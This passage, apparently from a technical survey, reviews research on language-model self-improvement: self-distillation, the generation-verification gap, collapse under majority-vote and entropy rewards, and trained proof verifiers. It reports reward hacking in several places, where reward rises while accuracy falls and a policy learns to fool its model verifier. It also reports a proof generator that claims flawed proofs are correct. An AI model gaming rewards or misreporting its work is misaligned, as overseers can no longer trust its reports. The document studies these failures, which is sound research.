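Self-distillation gives a model much denser feedback. Ordinary distillation trains a student model to match the token probabilities of a stronger teacher. In self-distillation, the same model is both student and teacher. The student writes a solution from the problem alone, and the teacher rereads it with extra information, such as a worked solution or an error message. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's.

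For a token y_t that the student wrote, the training signal can take the form of an advantage:

A_t = log π(y_t | x, c, y_<t) − log π(y_t | x, y_<t).

Here x is the problem, c is the extra material, and y_<t is the student's text so far. Suppose the student has written "5x = 6x −" and gives 7 a probability of 0.6 as the next token. The teacher, whose input includes the worked solution, gives 7 a probability of 0.1. The advantage of writing 7 is log(0.1/0.6), or −1.79. If the student gives the correct token, 14, a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.85, its advantage is +1.04. Methods that compare the full distributions use both differences, even though the student wrote only one of the tokens.

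The student and teacher have the same knowledge, so any new information about what is correct must come from c. A sixty-token solution receives at least sixty feedback values, but the model derives them all from its interpretation of one worked solution or one error message. Like STaR, self-distillation uses outside information, often more than an answer check provides.

### Self-distillation against sparse rewards

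Zhao and colleagues tested their version, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), with Qwen3 models on competition mathematics. The teacher saw complete reference solutions. OPSD used one rollout of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000. GRPO also wasted much of its sampling, because within 100 steps more than half of its batches had no variation in reward.

In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison for 50 steps with the same problems in the same order. The next table shows these results alongside two other comparisons, each with its own test set.

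| Study and task | Model | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | Self-distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 37.7 | 43.4 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 62.7 | 63.6 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 64.0 | 64.8 |
| Li and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | 34.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 62.3 | 62.8 | 60.1 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 64.1 | 63.4 | 60.8 |
| Li and colleagues, coding | Qwen3-8B | 71.3 | 70.5 | 71.9 |
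| Hübotter and colleagues, coding | Qwen3-8B | 27.9 | 41.2 | 48.8 |
| *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | – | 19.7 | 30.6 (reference solution), 35.8 (critique) |

Zhao and colleagues report the best score each method reached during training. At step 100, OPSD scored 63.4% with the 8-billion-parameter model and 61.4% with the 4-billion-parameter one, slightly below GRPO's best. OPSD also had more outside information, because its teacher read full solutions written by a more powerful model, whereas GRPO used only the final answers. Simply imitating those solutions lowered accuracy at all three model sizes, so how they were used mattered.

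The last row of the table needs even more caution because the test had only 30 problems and the researchers chose the best checkpoint separately for each measure. The critiques came from QwQ-32B, a much larger model that was given the reference solution. The result supports tailoring feedback to the student's own steps, but the student had a stronger teacher as well as denser feedback.

### What the teacher needs to see

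The effect of self-distillation did not seem to come from the reference answers themselves in two models tested by Li and colleagues. They showed the teacher only a final answer, which was either correct or deliberately wrong. If self-distillation works by passing on information from the reference solution, wrong answers should do harm. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 34.0% to 39.9% with correct answers, and to 42.2% and 40.8% with two kinds of wrong answer. OLMo-3-7B-Think fell from 63.5% to between 56.9% and 58.9%, again with little difference between correct and wrong answers.

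The extra text may instead change how the model reasons. Qwen3 models can think at length before answering or answer directly. When Li and colleagues paired a student in direct mode with a teacher in thinking mode, Qwen3-1.7B reached 40.8% with a reference solution and 41.0% without one. Zhao and colleagues used the same pairing, so much of their large gain with that model may have come from the teacher's mode rather than the solutions. If so, training brought out an ability the model already had, which is closer to sharpening than to learning from an answer.

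Reference solutions sometimes mattered. When Li and colleagues kept both roles in the same mode and limited rollouts to 256 tokens, full solutions raised average accuracy across five models by 0.9 percentage points, while solutions to unrelated problems lowered it by 0.7. The gain disappeared with rollouts of 1,024 tokens. OPSD also cut accuracy from 34.7% to 2.0% in a mathematics model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning.

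### Separating density from information

Hübotter and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that both the content and the density of the feedback help. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), gives the teacher the results of running a program and, where available, a correct attempt by the student. To test the content alone, they averaged the token advantages in each solution so that every token got the same value, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, so the richer information helped by itself. Using a separate value for each token improved the results further.

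They also tested SDPO on science questions and tool use, where the only outside feedback was whether each attempt succeeded. The teacher saw one of the student's successful attempts, so SDPO and GRPO had the same outside information. SDPO averaged 70.2% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. It did better on chemistry but worse on biology, and it needed at least one successful attempt per group to show the teacher. This suggests that denser feedback can help even without extra outside information.

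The benefit also depends on how well the model can interpret the text it is given. SDPO only slightly outperformed GRPO with the smaller Qwen3 models, and it performed worse than GRPO with the older Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### Confidence the student hasn't earned

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that the same method did badly on mathematics. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that normally reasons at length. GRPO raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 54.7% to 56.0%, while SDPO with full reference solutions lowered it by about 40%.

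Kim and colleagues attribute the decline to the teacher's confidence. On 100 difficult problems, the model averaged 13,054 tokens per solution and used words such as "wait" and "perhaps" 182 times. When shown a full solution, it used 1,873 tokens and such words nine times. A student that copies this style learns to reason as if it had been given the solution, and it stops checking its work when it hasn't.

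To test the explanation, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct solutions, written either with or without help. Accuracy on the same exam fell to 51.0% after training on the unaided solutions and to 20.2% after training on the aided ones. Because all the solutions were correct, checking their answers couldn't have detected the problem. But the aided solutions were only about one-sixth as long, so the damage may have come from losing useful reasoning steps as well as expressions of doubt.

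### Self-distillation from a vote

*On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces U-OPSD, which keeps the dense feedback but uses no outside information. The method takes a majority vote among the model's solutions and continues only if at least half of them agree. The longest solution with the majority answer becomes the teacher's reference, and the model trains on its own solutions that disagreed. When the majority is wrong, the method trains correct solutions towards the wrong answer, one token at a time. *B-OPSD* instead gives the teacher a brief the model has written about the problem.

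U-OPSD outperformed intrinsic rewards, including TTRL and RENT, by 7.0% to 11.3% on average with Qwen3 models in direct mode, but only by 0.8% to 1.4% in thinking mode. It also beat OPSD with real reference solutions by 3.2% and 2.3% in direct mode, and roughly matched it in thinking mode. A vote can hardly contain more correct information than a reference solution, so this result fits other evidence that correctness is only part of what the teacher passes on. The published scores are the best of several checkpoints from each run, and choosing a checkpoint by its benchmark score requires an answer key, even though the training did not use one.

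## When does self-improvement stall without an outside signal?

A model that trains on solutions it has judged itself can improve only while its judgements add something to what it already writes. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this as the generation-verification gap. A generator f writes solutions to a problem x, and a verifier g, which may be the same model, scores them. The scores then change how often each solution y appears:

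f_w(y|x) ∝ f(y|x) × w(score of y).

The function w turns a score into a weight. For a filter, it is 1 if the verifier accepts the solution and 0 otherwise. If J is average accuracy, the gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f_w) − J(f).

Suppose a model solves the fraction problem in six of ten attempts. When it checks its own work, it accepts five of the six correct solutions and one of the four faulty ones. Five of the six accepted solutions are correct, so filtering raises accuracy from 60% to 83%, a gap of 23 percentage points. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the room for improvement. Here that is 23 of a possible 40 points, or 58%.

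A model that learns to imitate the accepted solutions perfectly will then solve the problem 83% of the time. Further improvement depends on whether the verifier's mistakes are random. If they are, the model accepts five-sixths of its correct solutions and a quarter of its faulty ones in every round, which multiplies the odds of a correct solution by (5/6)/(1/4), or 3.3, each time. Accuracy rises to 94% in the next round and then to 98%. But if the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same solution, the faulty solution that passed in the first round will pass in every later one. The model then writes only solutions that it accepts, so the gap is zero and accuracy stays at 83%.

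### A gap that closes in two or three rounds

Song and colleagues tested self-improvement on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 base models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model checked its own solutions in writing, accepted or rejected each one, and then trained on those it had accepted. The difference in accuracy between the accepted solutions and all the solutions the model generated fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in all four models.

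The gap closed even faster with a verifier that wrote no check and used only the probability that the model assigned to the word "Correct". With the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap was close to zero after one round. Song and colleagues found that written checks improved accuracy slightly on most questions, while this verifier immediately pushed accuracy on each question towards 0% or 100%. We would expect roughly this result from a verifier whose verdict on a given solution is fixed. A written check can come out differently each time, so a faulty solution that passes once may fail later.

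The gaps were small to begin with. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, had gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points with each of three verifiers, and 3.7 points when a solution had to pass all three. When Song and colleagues asked the models to score their own solutions from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10 for every model.

Some apparent self-improvement was only better formatting. After the first round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models scored higher than their starting accuracy plus the gap. Song and colleagues traced the excess to the grading program, which accepts answers only in a set format. Before training, a more lenient program that accepted other formats found extra correct answers, but after one round the two programs gave matching results. If a model starts at 50% with a gap of 5 points and scores 62% after training, only 5 of the 12 points come from selecting better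 solutions. Accuracy before and after training isn't enough to separate gains from better selection and gains from better formatting.

The loop also narrowed the range of problems the models could solve at all. Song and colleagues measured this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. As the rounds went on, pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, and the same pattern appeared on MATH. Suppose a model solves one problem in 60% of attempts and another in 5%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.5%. The average success rate of a single attempt rises from 33% to 48%. But with 64 attempts, the chance of solving the harder problem at least once falls from 96% to 27%. Song and colleagues suggest that the models fail to recognise rare correct answers and settle on common wrong ones.

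### When checking is no easier than solving

The loop depends on the model being better at checking than at solving, which isn't true of every task. A model that doesn't know the answer to a trivia question has little to check a guess against. Sudoku should be easier to check than to solve, because finding a solution takes search, while checking one only means looking for repeated numbers. Song and colleagues tested both kinds of task, with 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions dataset and 288 sudoku puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid. For trivia, the table gives the better of two filters.

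| Qwen-2 model | Trivia accuracy (%) | Trivia gap (points) | Sudoku accuracy (%) | Sudoku gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 13.9 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.79 | 2.1 | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.28 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

On trivia, filtering the models' own answers barely improved accuracy at any model size. On sudoku, it nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy, to about 26%, but didn't help the smaller ones. Models of about 70 billion parameters from two other families, Qwen-1.5 and Llama 3.1, also gained. Sudoku solutions are easy to check in theory, but Song and colleagues suggest that smaller models can't do it because their training data shows people checking mathematics but not sudoku, and they can't reason well enough to work out how.

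In mathematics too, the relative gap grew with pretraining compute, at least when the model checked the answer in writing and scored it. Song and colleagues report that with almost every verifier, the smallest models had no positive gap, although in their comparison of filters the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model had a gap of 3.4 points with one filter. When they used different models as generator and verifier, the gap grew with a stronger verifier and shrank with a stronger generator, whose mistakes are harder to spot.

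### Equations for a plateau

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, try to predict the whole course of training from the gap between solver and verifier. The solver is a single sampled solution, and the verifier is the solution the model picks from several by discarding those it scores poorly and keeping the one of the rest with the highest average token probability.

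They measure both by uncertainty, the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to these solutions, so lower is better. If U_s is the solver's uncertainty, U_v is the verifier's and G = U_s − U_v is the gap, their model is

dU_s/dt = −αE and dU_v/dt = −βE, where E ≈ kG − b.

Time t counts passes through the training data, called epochs. E is the force driving improvement, and α and β are how strongly the solver and the verifier respond to it. Since α is larger than β, the solver catches up and the gap closes exponentially:

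G(t) ≈ (G(0) − b/k) e^(−k(α−β)t) + b/k.

The solver's final uncertainty is U_s(0) − α(G(0) − b/k)/(α − β).

Suppose the solver's uncertainty starts at 100 and the verifier's at 80, with α = 0.3, β = 0.1, k = 1 and b = 0. The gap between them shrinks by 18% per epoch, from 20 to 2.7 after ten epochs, and both uncertainties approach 70. The solver's uncertainty therefore falls by 30 in the limit, more than the original gap, because the verifier's uncertainty also falls.

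Sun and colleagues fitted exponential curves to ten epochs of training with Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and each curve explained more than 90% of the variation. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a curve with an adjustable height, speed and limit will fit many smooth declines. According to the paper, a larger initial gap between the solver and verifier lowers the solver's final uncertainty by β/(α − β) per unit, but this holds only if the verifier's starting point stays the same. A larger gap then means a worse solver at the start. In the example, a solver that started with an uncertainty of 110 instead of 100 would finish at 65 instead of 70. It's hard to see why a worse solver should end up better, so the equations are probably more useful for describing one run than for comparing models.

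A separate test on three versions of a 1-billion-parameter model fits the general idea better. The version with the least earlier training had the largest initial gap and improved fastest, while one already trained with reinforcement learning had little left to gain.

The equations also predict that a fixed amount of outside data will help about equally whenever it is added. To test this, Sun and colleagues replaced some of the model's chosen solutions with solutions from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, either in the first epoch, in the eighth, or evenly throughout training. The table gives accuracy on the training problems.

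| Training | Phi-4-mini, MATH (%) | Phi-4-mini, GSM8K (%) | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH (%) | Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 73.4 | 36.0 | 63.1 |
| Own solutions only | 45.1 | 88.5 | 49.2 | 88.7 |
| Outside data early | 46.3 | 88.5 | 53.5 | 88.3 |
| Outside data evenly | 46.6 | 88.4 | 52.7 | 88.2 |
| Outside data late | 45.8 | 88.9 | 51.3 | 87.2 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the timing of outside data matters little, but in three of their four model-benchmark pairs the data hardly helped, so its timing could hardly matter. In the fourth, Llama-3.2-3B on MATH, early data raised accuracy by 4.3 points and late data by only 2.1. Self-training alone brought gains of 13 to 26 points, far more than the gaps that Song and colleagues measured, though some of these gains may come from better formatting.

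### Rising reward, falling accuracy

In Sun and colleagues' equations, the solver and the verifier can only improve, so self-improvement may level off but never does harm. In practice, longer runs of reinforcement learning on intrinsic rewards have lowered accuracy. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, about 17,000 mathematics problems, using either the true answers or a majority vote among the model's own solutions. On three sets of competition problems, training on the vote at first worked as well as training on the true answers, and sometimes better. Later, the reward from the vote kept rising while accuracy fell. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that He and colleagues cite, also examined reward hacking in training on a majority vote.

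To track the decline, He and colleagues measured reward accuracy, the share of solutions for which the vote and the answer key give the same reward. A wrong vote misgrades fewer solutions when the model's answers vary. If three of eight solutions share a wrong answer and the other five are wrong in different ways, the vote misgrades only those three, but it misgrades all eight if they all share the same wrong answer.

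He and colleagues then varied four training settings for each of five intrinsic rewards, and accuracy eventually fell in nearly every combination. When they combined the settings that had kept training most stable, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

Some settings strongly affected how soon the model collapsed. It normally generated solutions to 64 problems and learned from them all in one update. When it made many small updates instead, it collapsed within 20 steps, because its later updates relied on rewards from an earlier version of itself. Using more solutions per vote also made it collapse sooner. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 solutions and within 220 with 16, but lasted a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. This is surprising because larger votes are more reliable, but the less common answer sometimes wins a small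 vote, which may slow the model's drift towards a single answer.

A KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. He and colleagues conclude that the penalty isn't worth using, but they set its weight to just 0.005. This weight allows the odds of the majority answer to grow by a factor of e^200 under the formula for a vote with a fixed reference policy, which is practically no restraint. A weight near 1 would restrain the model much more, but would presumably also reduce its early gains. The test doesn't show whether a weight that large would prevent a collapse.

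The five rewards also failed in different ways:

- **Probability of the whole solution.** The model's answers became too short.
- **Average entropy, and average log-probability.** The model padded its solutions with repeated text.
- **Majority vote and self-certainty.** Accuracy declined most slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. The vote depends only on final answers, so repetition or brevity earns nothing directly.

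### Why accuracy falls instead of levelling off

If training only sharpened the model, making it certain of its original majority answer to each problem, accuracy would level off at that of the original majority vote rather than collapse. In 22 of He and colleagues' 25 runs on single problems, the model settled on its original majority answer. Two of the other runs went from wrong to right, and in these the solution with the highest reward was usually correct. The third went from right to wrong, and its highest-reward solution kept switching between the two.

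In a full collapse, by contrast, reward accuracy falls below 1%. This means nearly all the model's solutions are wrong and the vote rewards them anyway, even on problems the model used to solve. Training on some problems must therefore have changed its answers to others.

The same kind of interaction can lift a model above the limit that sharpening implies. He et al. trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, using only the majority vote as the training signal. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model's majority vote among 1,024 solutions was correct on 50.8% of the problems. After training, its single solutions were correct 68.1% of the time. The 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 37.3% with the vote to 48.9% with single solutions. The majority vote is recomputed as the model changes, so what the model learns on one problem can correct the vote on another.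 However, the larger model's 17-point gain amounts to only about five of the 30 problems.

### Small sets of problems

The number of training problems made the clearest difference to stability. He et al. trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. It remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more it learned to raise the reward at the expense of accuracy. When they repeated the experiment with three random seeds for the sets of 32, 128 and 512, the model never collapsed on 32 problems and always collapsed on 512.

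He and colleagues suggest that the model can learn a few problems individually, whereas a large set forces it to change its general behaviour. After 600 steps on 32 problems, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.057, and on 512 problems it was about twice that. A simpler explanation may be that the model was stable on the small set because it had practically stopped learning. It soon gave the same answer every time to nearly every problem, which leaves GRPO's advantages at zero.

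Training on majority votes can help even when the votes are wrong. In another run, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the votes matched the true answers, yet the model hadn't collapsed and its accuracy on two competition sets had improved. It can't have gained from learning those answers, so training seems to have brought out a more effective way of working, or at least one better suited to the test, as it did with the wrong reference answers in Li and colleagues' self-distillation tests.

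Intrinsic rewards are more promising for adapting a model to a small set of problems at the time of use than for training on a large dataset. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of the 2023 AMC, accuracy rose and then held steady on both those problems and the 2024 AIME. When they trained on all of DAPO-17k instead, accuracy rose and then fell.

Self-play systems such as R-Zero instead keep generating new problems. The solver is unsure of its answers to these problems, so its advantages don't shrink to zero, which removes one cause of a plateau. But the solver still learns from a majority vote, so training on an endless supply of new problems may be more like training on the large datasets, where it collapsed, than on the small ones. Errors in one round's votes also carry over to the model that votes in the next round.

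### Using collapse as a test

Models trained on a majority vote differed greatly in how long they lasted before collapsing, and He and colleagues propose using this to decide which ones are worth training with true answers. They define the collapse step as the first step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key. The collapse step predicted this gain at least as well as the difference between pass@256 and pass@1, a common measure of a model's unused ability.

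The test is faster with settings that induce collapse. Under these settings, the seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. He et al. estimate that the seven runs needed 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for training every model with true answers.

Three models failed almost at once, and the other four lasted over 100 steps. Much of the correlation could come from the difference between these two groups, in which case the test would identify poor candidates without ranking the good ones. The collapse step as defined also can't be calculated without the true answers, because reward accuracy compares the vote's rewards with the true ones, although the paper claims that the test needs no answer key. A unanimous vote might be a warning sign, but it can also mean that the model is right.

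### Other models, and a reward for brevity

Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, compared five intrinsic rewards on four models. Every run eventually collapsed, so they stopped each one at its highest validation accuracy and tested that version. If accuracy fell from the start, they recorded only a collapse. The table gives the average accuracy of single solutions on six mathematics benchmarks.

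| Model | Before training (%) | Answer key (%) | Total entropy (%) | Average entropy (%) | Length penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.7 | 51.0 | 52.2 | 51.2 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.0 | 62.6 | 60.7 | 55.7 | 63.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.9 | 47.4 | 44.4 | 44.0 | 44.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.9 | 26.4 | Collapse | Collapse | Collapse |

The best intrinsic reward was the length penalty, which gives shorter solutions a higher reward whether they are right or wrong. With both Qwen models, it did slightly better than a reward based on the answer key. Brevity alone seems unlikely to teach mathematics, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the limit of 4,096 tokens per solution explains part of the result. A model that reasons at length may reach the limit before it gives an answer, and the penalty teaches it to finish in time.

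Their tests with a limit of about 8,000 tokens support this. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 9.2% on the 2026 AIME with the shorter limit and 28.1% with the longer one. Training with the length penalty under the shorter limit raised the score to 36.7%, so the longer limit alone produced over two-thirds of that improvement. With the longer limit, a different reward outperformed the length penalty, and intrinsic rewards still improved on the untrained model. As with the formatting gains on GSM8K, a model can get more answers marked correct without getting better at solving problems.

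A fifth reward, which summed a measure of confidence over all tokens, encouraged longer solutions and made every model it was tried on collapse from the start. Zhang and colleagues compared these failures by measuring how widely the entropy of different kinds of words ranged during training. This reward reduced the range to almost nothing in Qwen3-8B, while the total-entropy reward made it enormous in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Collapse can evidently involve too little variation or too much, so a single measure such as entropy may miss it.

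### Is collapse inevitable?

He et al. describe collapse as a basic limitation rather than an engineering problem, inevitable once training goes beyond what the model knows. Their results include exceptions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on a much stronger model's solutions, kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout the run. Training on self-certainty also remained stable whatever the number of solutions per problem, although it brought little improvement. But these exceptions might have failed with more training. At the default settings, a run was only one pass through the data, or about 270 steps, and the most stable run of the original model lasted about 1,000 steps before it collapsed.

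Larger models do not necessarily train for longer before collapsing. Qwen3-4B collapsed before Qwen3-1.7B, and an 8-billion-parameter version of OctoThinker, a Llama model with extra mathematical training, collapsed about 40 steps before the 3-billion-parameter version. He et al. suggest that larger models are more sensitive to errors in the vote. Another possible explanation is that larger models learn faster and so reach the same point in fewer steps. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, and no model in either study of collapse had more than 8 billion parameters. Both studies also trained almost entirely on mathematics, where answers are short and easy to compare.

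There is a much stronger case that self-improvement eventually plateaus than that it inevitably collapses. A model's own judgements can only help it make better use of what it already knows. Song and colleagues found that even models with 72 billion parameters stopped gaining from this within a few rounds. This limit does not imply that accuracy will fall afterwards. Whether it falls seems to depend on the reward, the number of problems, how far the policy can move and when training stops.

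Stopping training in time is hard because the reward keeps rising as accuracy falls. Zhang and colleagues chose their stopping points by checking accuracy on validation problems with known answers, so the scores in their table, like those published for U-OPSD, depended on an answer key.

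## What does an outside signal add, and where does it level off?

Researchers have tied rewards more closely to correctness to keep reward and accuracy from diverging. Their checks range from a model reviewing its own arithmetic to experts grading proofs. These checks often let training improve the model for longer, but progress still slows eventually.

### A model that checks its own arithmetic

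He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 7 and 8 and a target of 45, finding (7 + 8) × 3 takes some searching, but checking it takes one addition and one multiplication. The model wrote an expression, then judged whether it used each given number once and reached the target.

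Both models became more accurate with this self-verification than with a reward for confidence (the average log-probability of the solution). Around step 200, the policy started to exploit the check and the rewards became less accurate. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of correct solutions kept rising.

The paper also mentions using a "ground truth scoring function" to compute rewards. This function probably supplied rewards only in the comparison run with true answers, and measured accuracy in the others. If it had rewarded the self-verifying model, the experiment would show only that answer checks work. That seems unlikely, because the rewards would then have been 100% accurate throughout, and because the paper plots a separate self-verification reward that it calls the proxy used in training.

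He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward because checking is easier than solving. But the model itself gives the verdict, so this is still self-improvement in the narrower sense. The experiment shows the benefit of a large generation-verification gap, as with sudoku. He and colleagues also argue that a verifier of arithmetic stays reliable however capable the policy becomes. That is true of a program that evaluates the expression, but a policy can learn to fool a model used as the verifier, as it did around step 200.

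The wording of the check mattered too. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of the two prompts, the one that told it not to look for a new expression itself. The instruction-tuned version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to over 80%.

### Checking the working as well as the answer

Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, used a program to check the reasoning. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote eight solutions to each of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems and trained on those that passed a filter. The strictest filter required a correct answer and at least 80% correct arithmetic among the calculations the program could read. It also checked for contradictory values and impossible results, such as a negative number of people. Another version trained the model to prefer solutions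 that passed every check over those that only had the right answer.

The model started at 80.5% on GSM8K and 45.5% on MATH-500, a set of harder problems it did not train on. Self-BLEU measures how much the wording of different solutions to the same problem overlaps, so a lower score means more varied wording.

| Filter | GSM8K, round 1 (%) | GSM8K, round 3 (%) | GSM8K, round 5 (%) | MATH-500, round 5 (%) | Self-BLEU, round 5 |
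|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 78.1 | 73.2 | 41.4 | 0.64 |
| Majority vote | 84.0 | 86.1 | 85.1 | 48.0 | 0.40 |
| Answer key | 84.8 | 86.6 | 85.8 | 46.2 | 0.41 |
| Answer key and reasoning checks | 84.2 | 88.2 | 91.0 | 51.2 | 0.35 |
| The same, with preference training | 84.5 | 88.9 | 91.2 | 51.8 | 0.34 |

Filtering solutions by the answer key worked only slightly better than filtering by majority vote on GSM8K, and worse on MATH-500. The two filters kept almost the same share of solutions in the first round, 78% and 80%, so the true answers added little on problems this easy. Accuracy kept rising through all five rounds only with the reasoning checks.

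It is less clear why the checks helped. They rejected 34% of the solutions with correct answers, and Zhang calls these rejected solutions lucky guesses. In ProcessBench, people found mistakes in only 3.5% of the correct-answer solutions to GSM8K problems, and those solutions came from older models. The checks probably also reject sound work. For example, they flag a solution if a quantity with the same name changes by more than half after a gap of more than two steps, which can happen when a solution calculates two different totals.

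The gain may also come partly from shorter reasoning. The test allowed 2,048 tokens per solution, which is tight for a model that reasons at length, and the low starting scores suggest that the model often reached the limit before finishing. A filter that happened to select short, tidy solutions would train it to finish within the limit, as the length penalty did in Zhang, Cheng and Chu's experiments. Zhang also cautions that the stability of these methods over many rounds "remains to be confirmed".

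### Why imitation alone has no direction

Without a filter, the training objective did not favor improvement. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) point out in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that a model trained to imitate its own output does best by staying exactly as it is. Any change comes from something else in the procedure.

One such cause is limited sampling. Diversity can be measured by 1 − Σ q_i², the chance that two sampled answers differ, where q_i is the probability of answer i. If each new model copies the answer frequencies in N samples from the previous model, each round multiplies diversity by 1 − 1/N on average. With eight samples per round, about half the diversity remains after five rounds.

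Zhang's sampling settings pushed in the same direction. A temperature of 0.7 raises each token's probability to the power 1/0.7 before rescaling, which favours tokens that were already likely. If the model copied these samples perfectly, five rounds would sharpen its distribution without any reward, raising the original probabilities to about the sixth power.

Outside data can give the process a direction. Zenil and colleagues describe each new model Q_(t+1) as a mixture of the current model Q_t and a fixed outside distribution P:

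Q_(t+1) = α_t P + (1 − α_t) Q_t.

Here α_t is the share of outside data in round t. Each round multiplies the difference from P by 1 − α_t. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the difference approaches zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it levels off at half its original size. A model can therefore approach P with a smaller and smaller share of outside data, provided that the share does not fall too quickly.

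They also ran a toy experiment with a learner that searches small programs, not a language model. Each of 48 hidden programs produced a sequence of 0s and 1s. The learner saw the first eight digits, chose a program that fitted them, and received one more digit in each of 14 cycles.

| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on the next 64 digits (%) | Hidden program found (%) | Average cycles to find it |
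|---|---|---|---|
| The learner's own prediction | 53.8 | 2.1 | – |
| True digit at a random position | 99.0 | 87.5 | 7.25 |
| True digit where the learner was least certain | 100 | 100 | 5.04 |

In all three versions, the learner's program fitted every digit the learner had accepted, so its internal consistency didn't show whether it was right. The result is almost guaranteed by the design, since the hidden program was always within the search and the true digits were never wrong. The comparison between random and targeted checks is more informative. Targeted checks cut the average time by about 30%. Asking people to label the solutions that a reward model scores highest applies the same idea.

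### Ranking solutions that have already passed

An outside check can also be combined with a signal from the model itself. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) gave a solution a high score if the model's uncertainty varied over the whole solution but changed smoothly from one part to the next.

In the offline experiment, Qwen3-1.7B trained only on solutions to past AIME problems that matched an answer key. Giving more weight to high-scoring solutions raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 27.6% to 29.5%, a gain of 1.93 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 3.44).

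In the online experiment, a majority vote replaced the answer key, and the score ranked the solutions that agreed with the vote. The abstract reports a gain of 2.08 points over the vote alone. But the paper's uncertainty analysis estimates the gain at 1.22 points, with an interval from −0.25 to 2.85, so there may have been no gain. Comparing the two experiments suggests that the score is more useful after a real correctness check, but they also used different problems and training methods.

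When every solution agrees with the vote, rewards in the online version differ only because of the score, which can change each one by at most 0.05. GRPO divides these differences by their own standard deviation, so they still produce a full-sized update. As a side effect, training can continue on problems that would otherwise provide no signal, but only the model's token probabilities determine the direction of those updates.

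The score also did not favour better-looking reasoning. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, a separate language model rated the favoured solutions slightly worse than randomly chosen correct ones. For a 4-billion-parameter model, it rated the two groups about the same. How good a solution looks is evidently different from how useful it is for training.

### A trained verifier for proofs

A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a language model, the verifier, to grade proofs. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of the proofs. A complete proof got 1, a sound proof with minor gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof got 0. The verifier learned to write an analysis of each proof and predict the expert score, with a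 reward of one minus the size of its error.

A verifier could still give a faulty proof the right score while citing a fault that wasn't there. The researchers therefore asked experts to grade the verifier's analyses as well, and trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, on those grades. The verifier's reward then depended on whether its criticisms were real. The average quality score of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the meta-verifier itself assigned these scores.

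Next, the verifier's score became the reward for a proof generator. When the generator had to assess its own work, it tended to claim that its proofs were correct even when the verifier easily found errors. The researchers addressed this by rewarding both the proof and the self-assessment:

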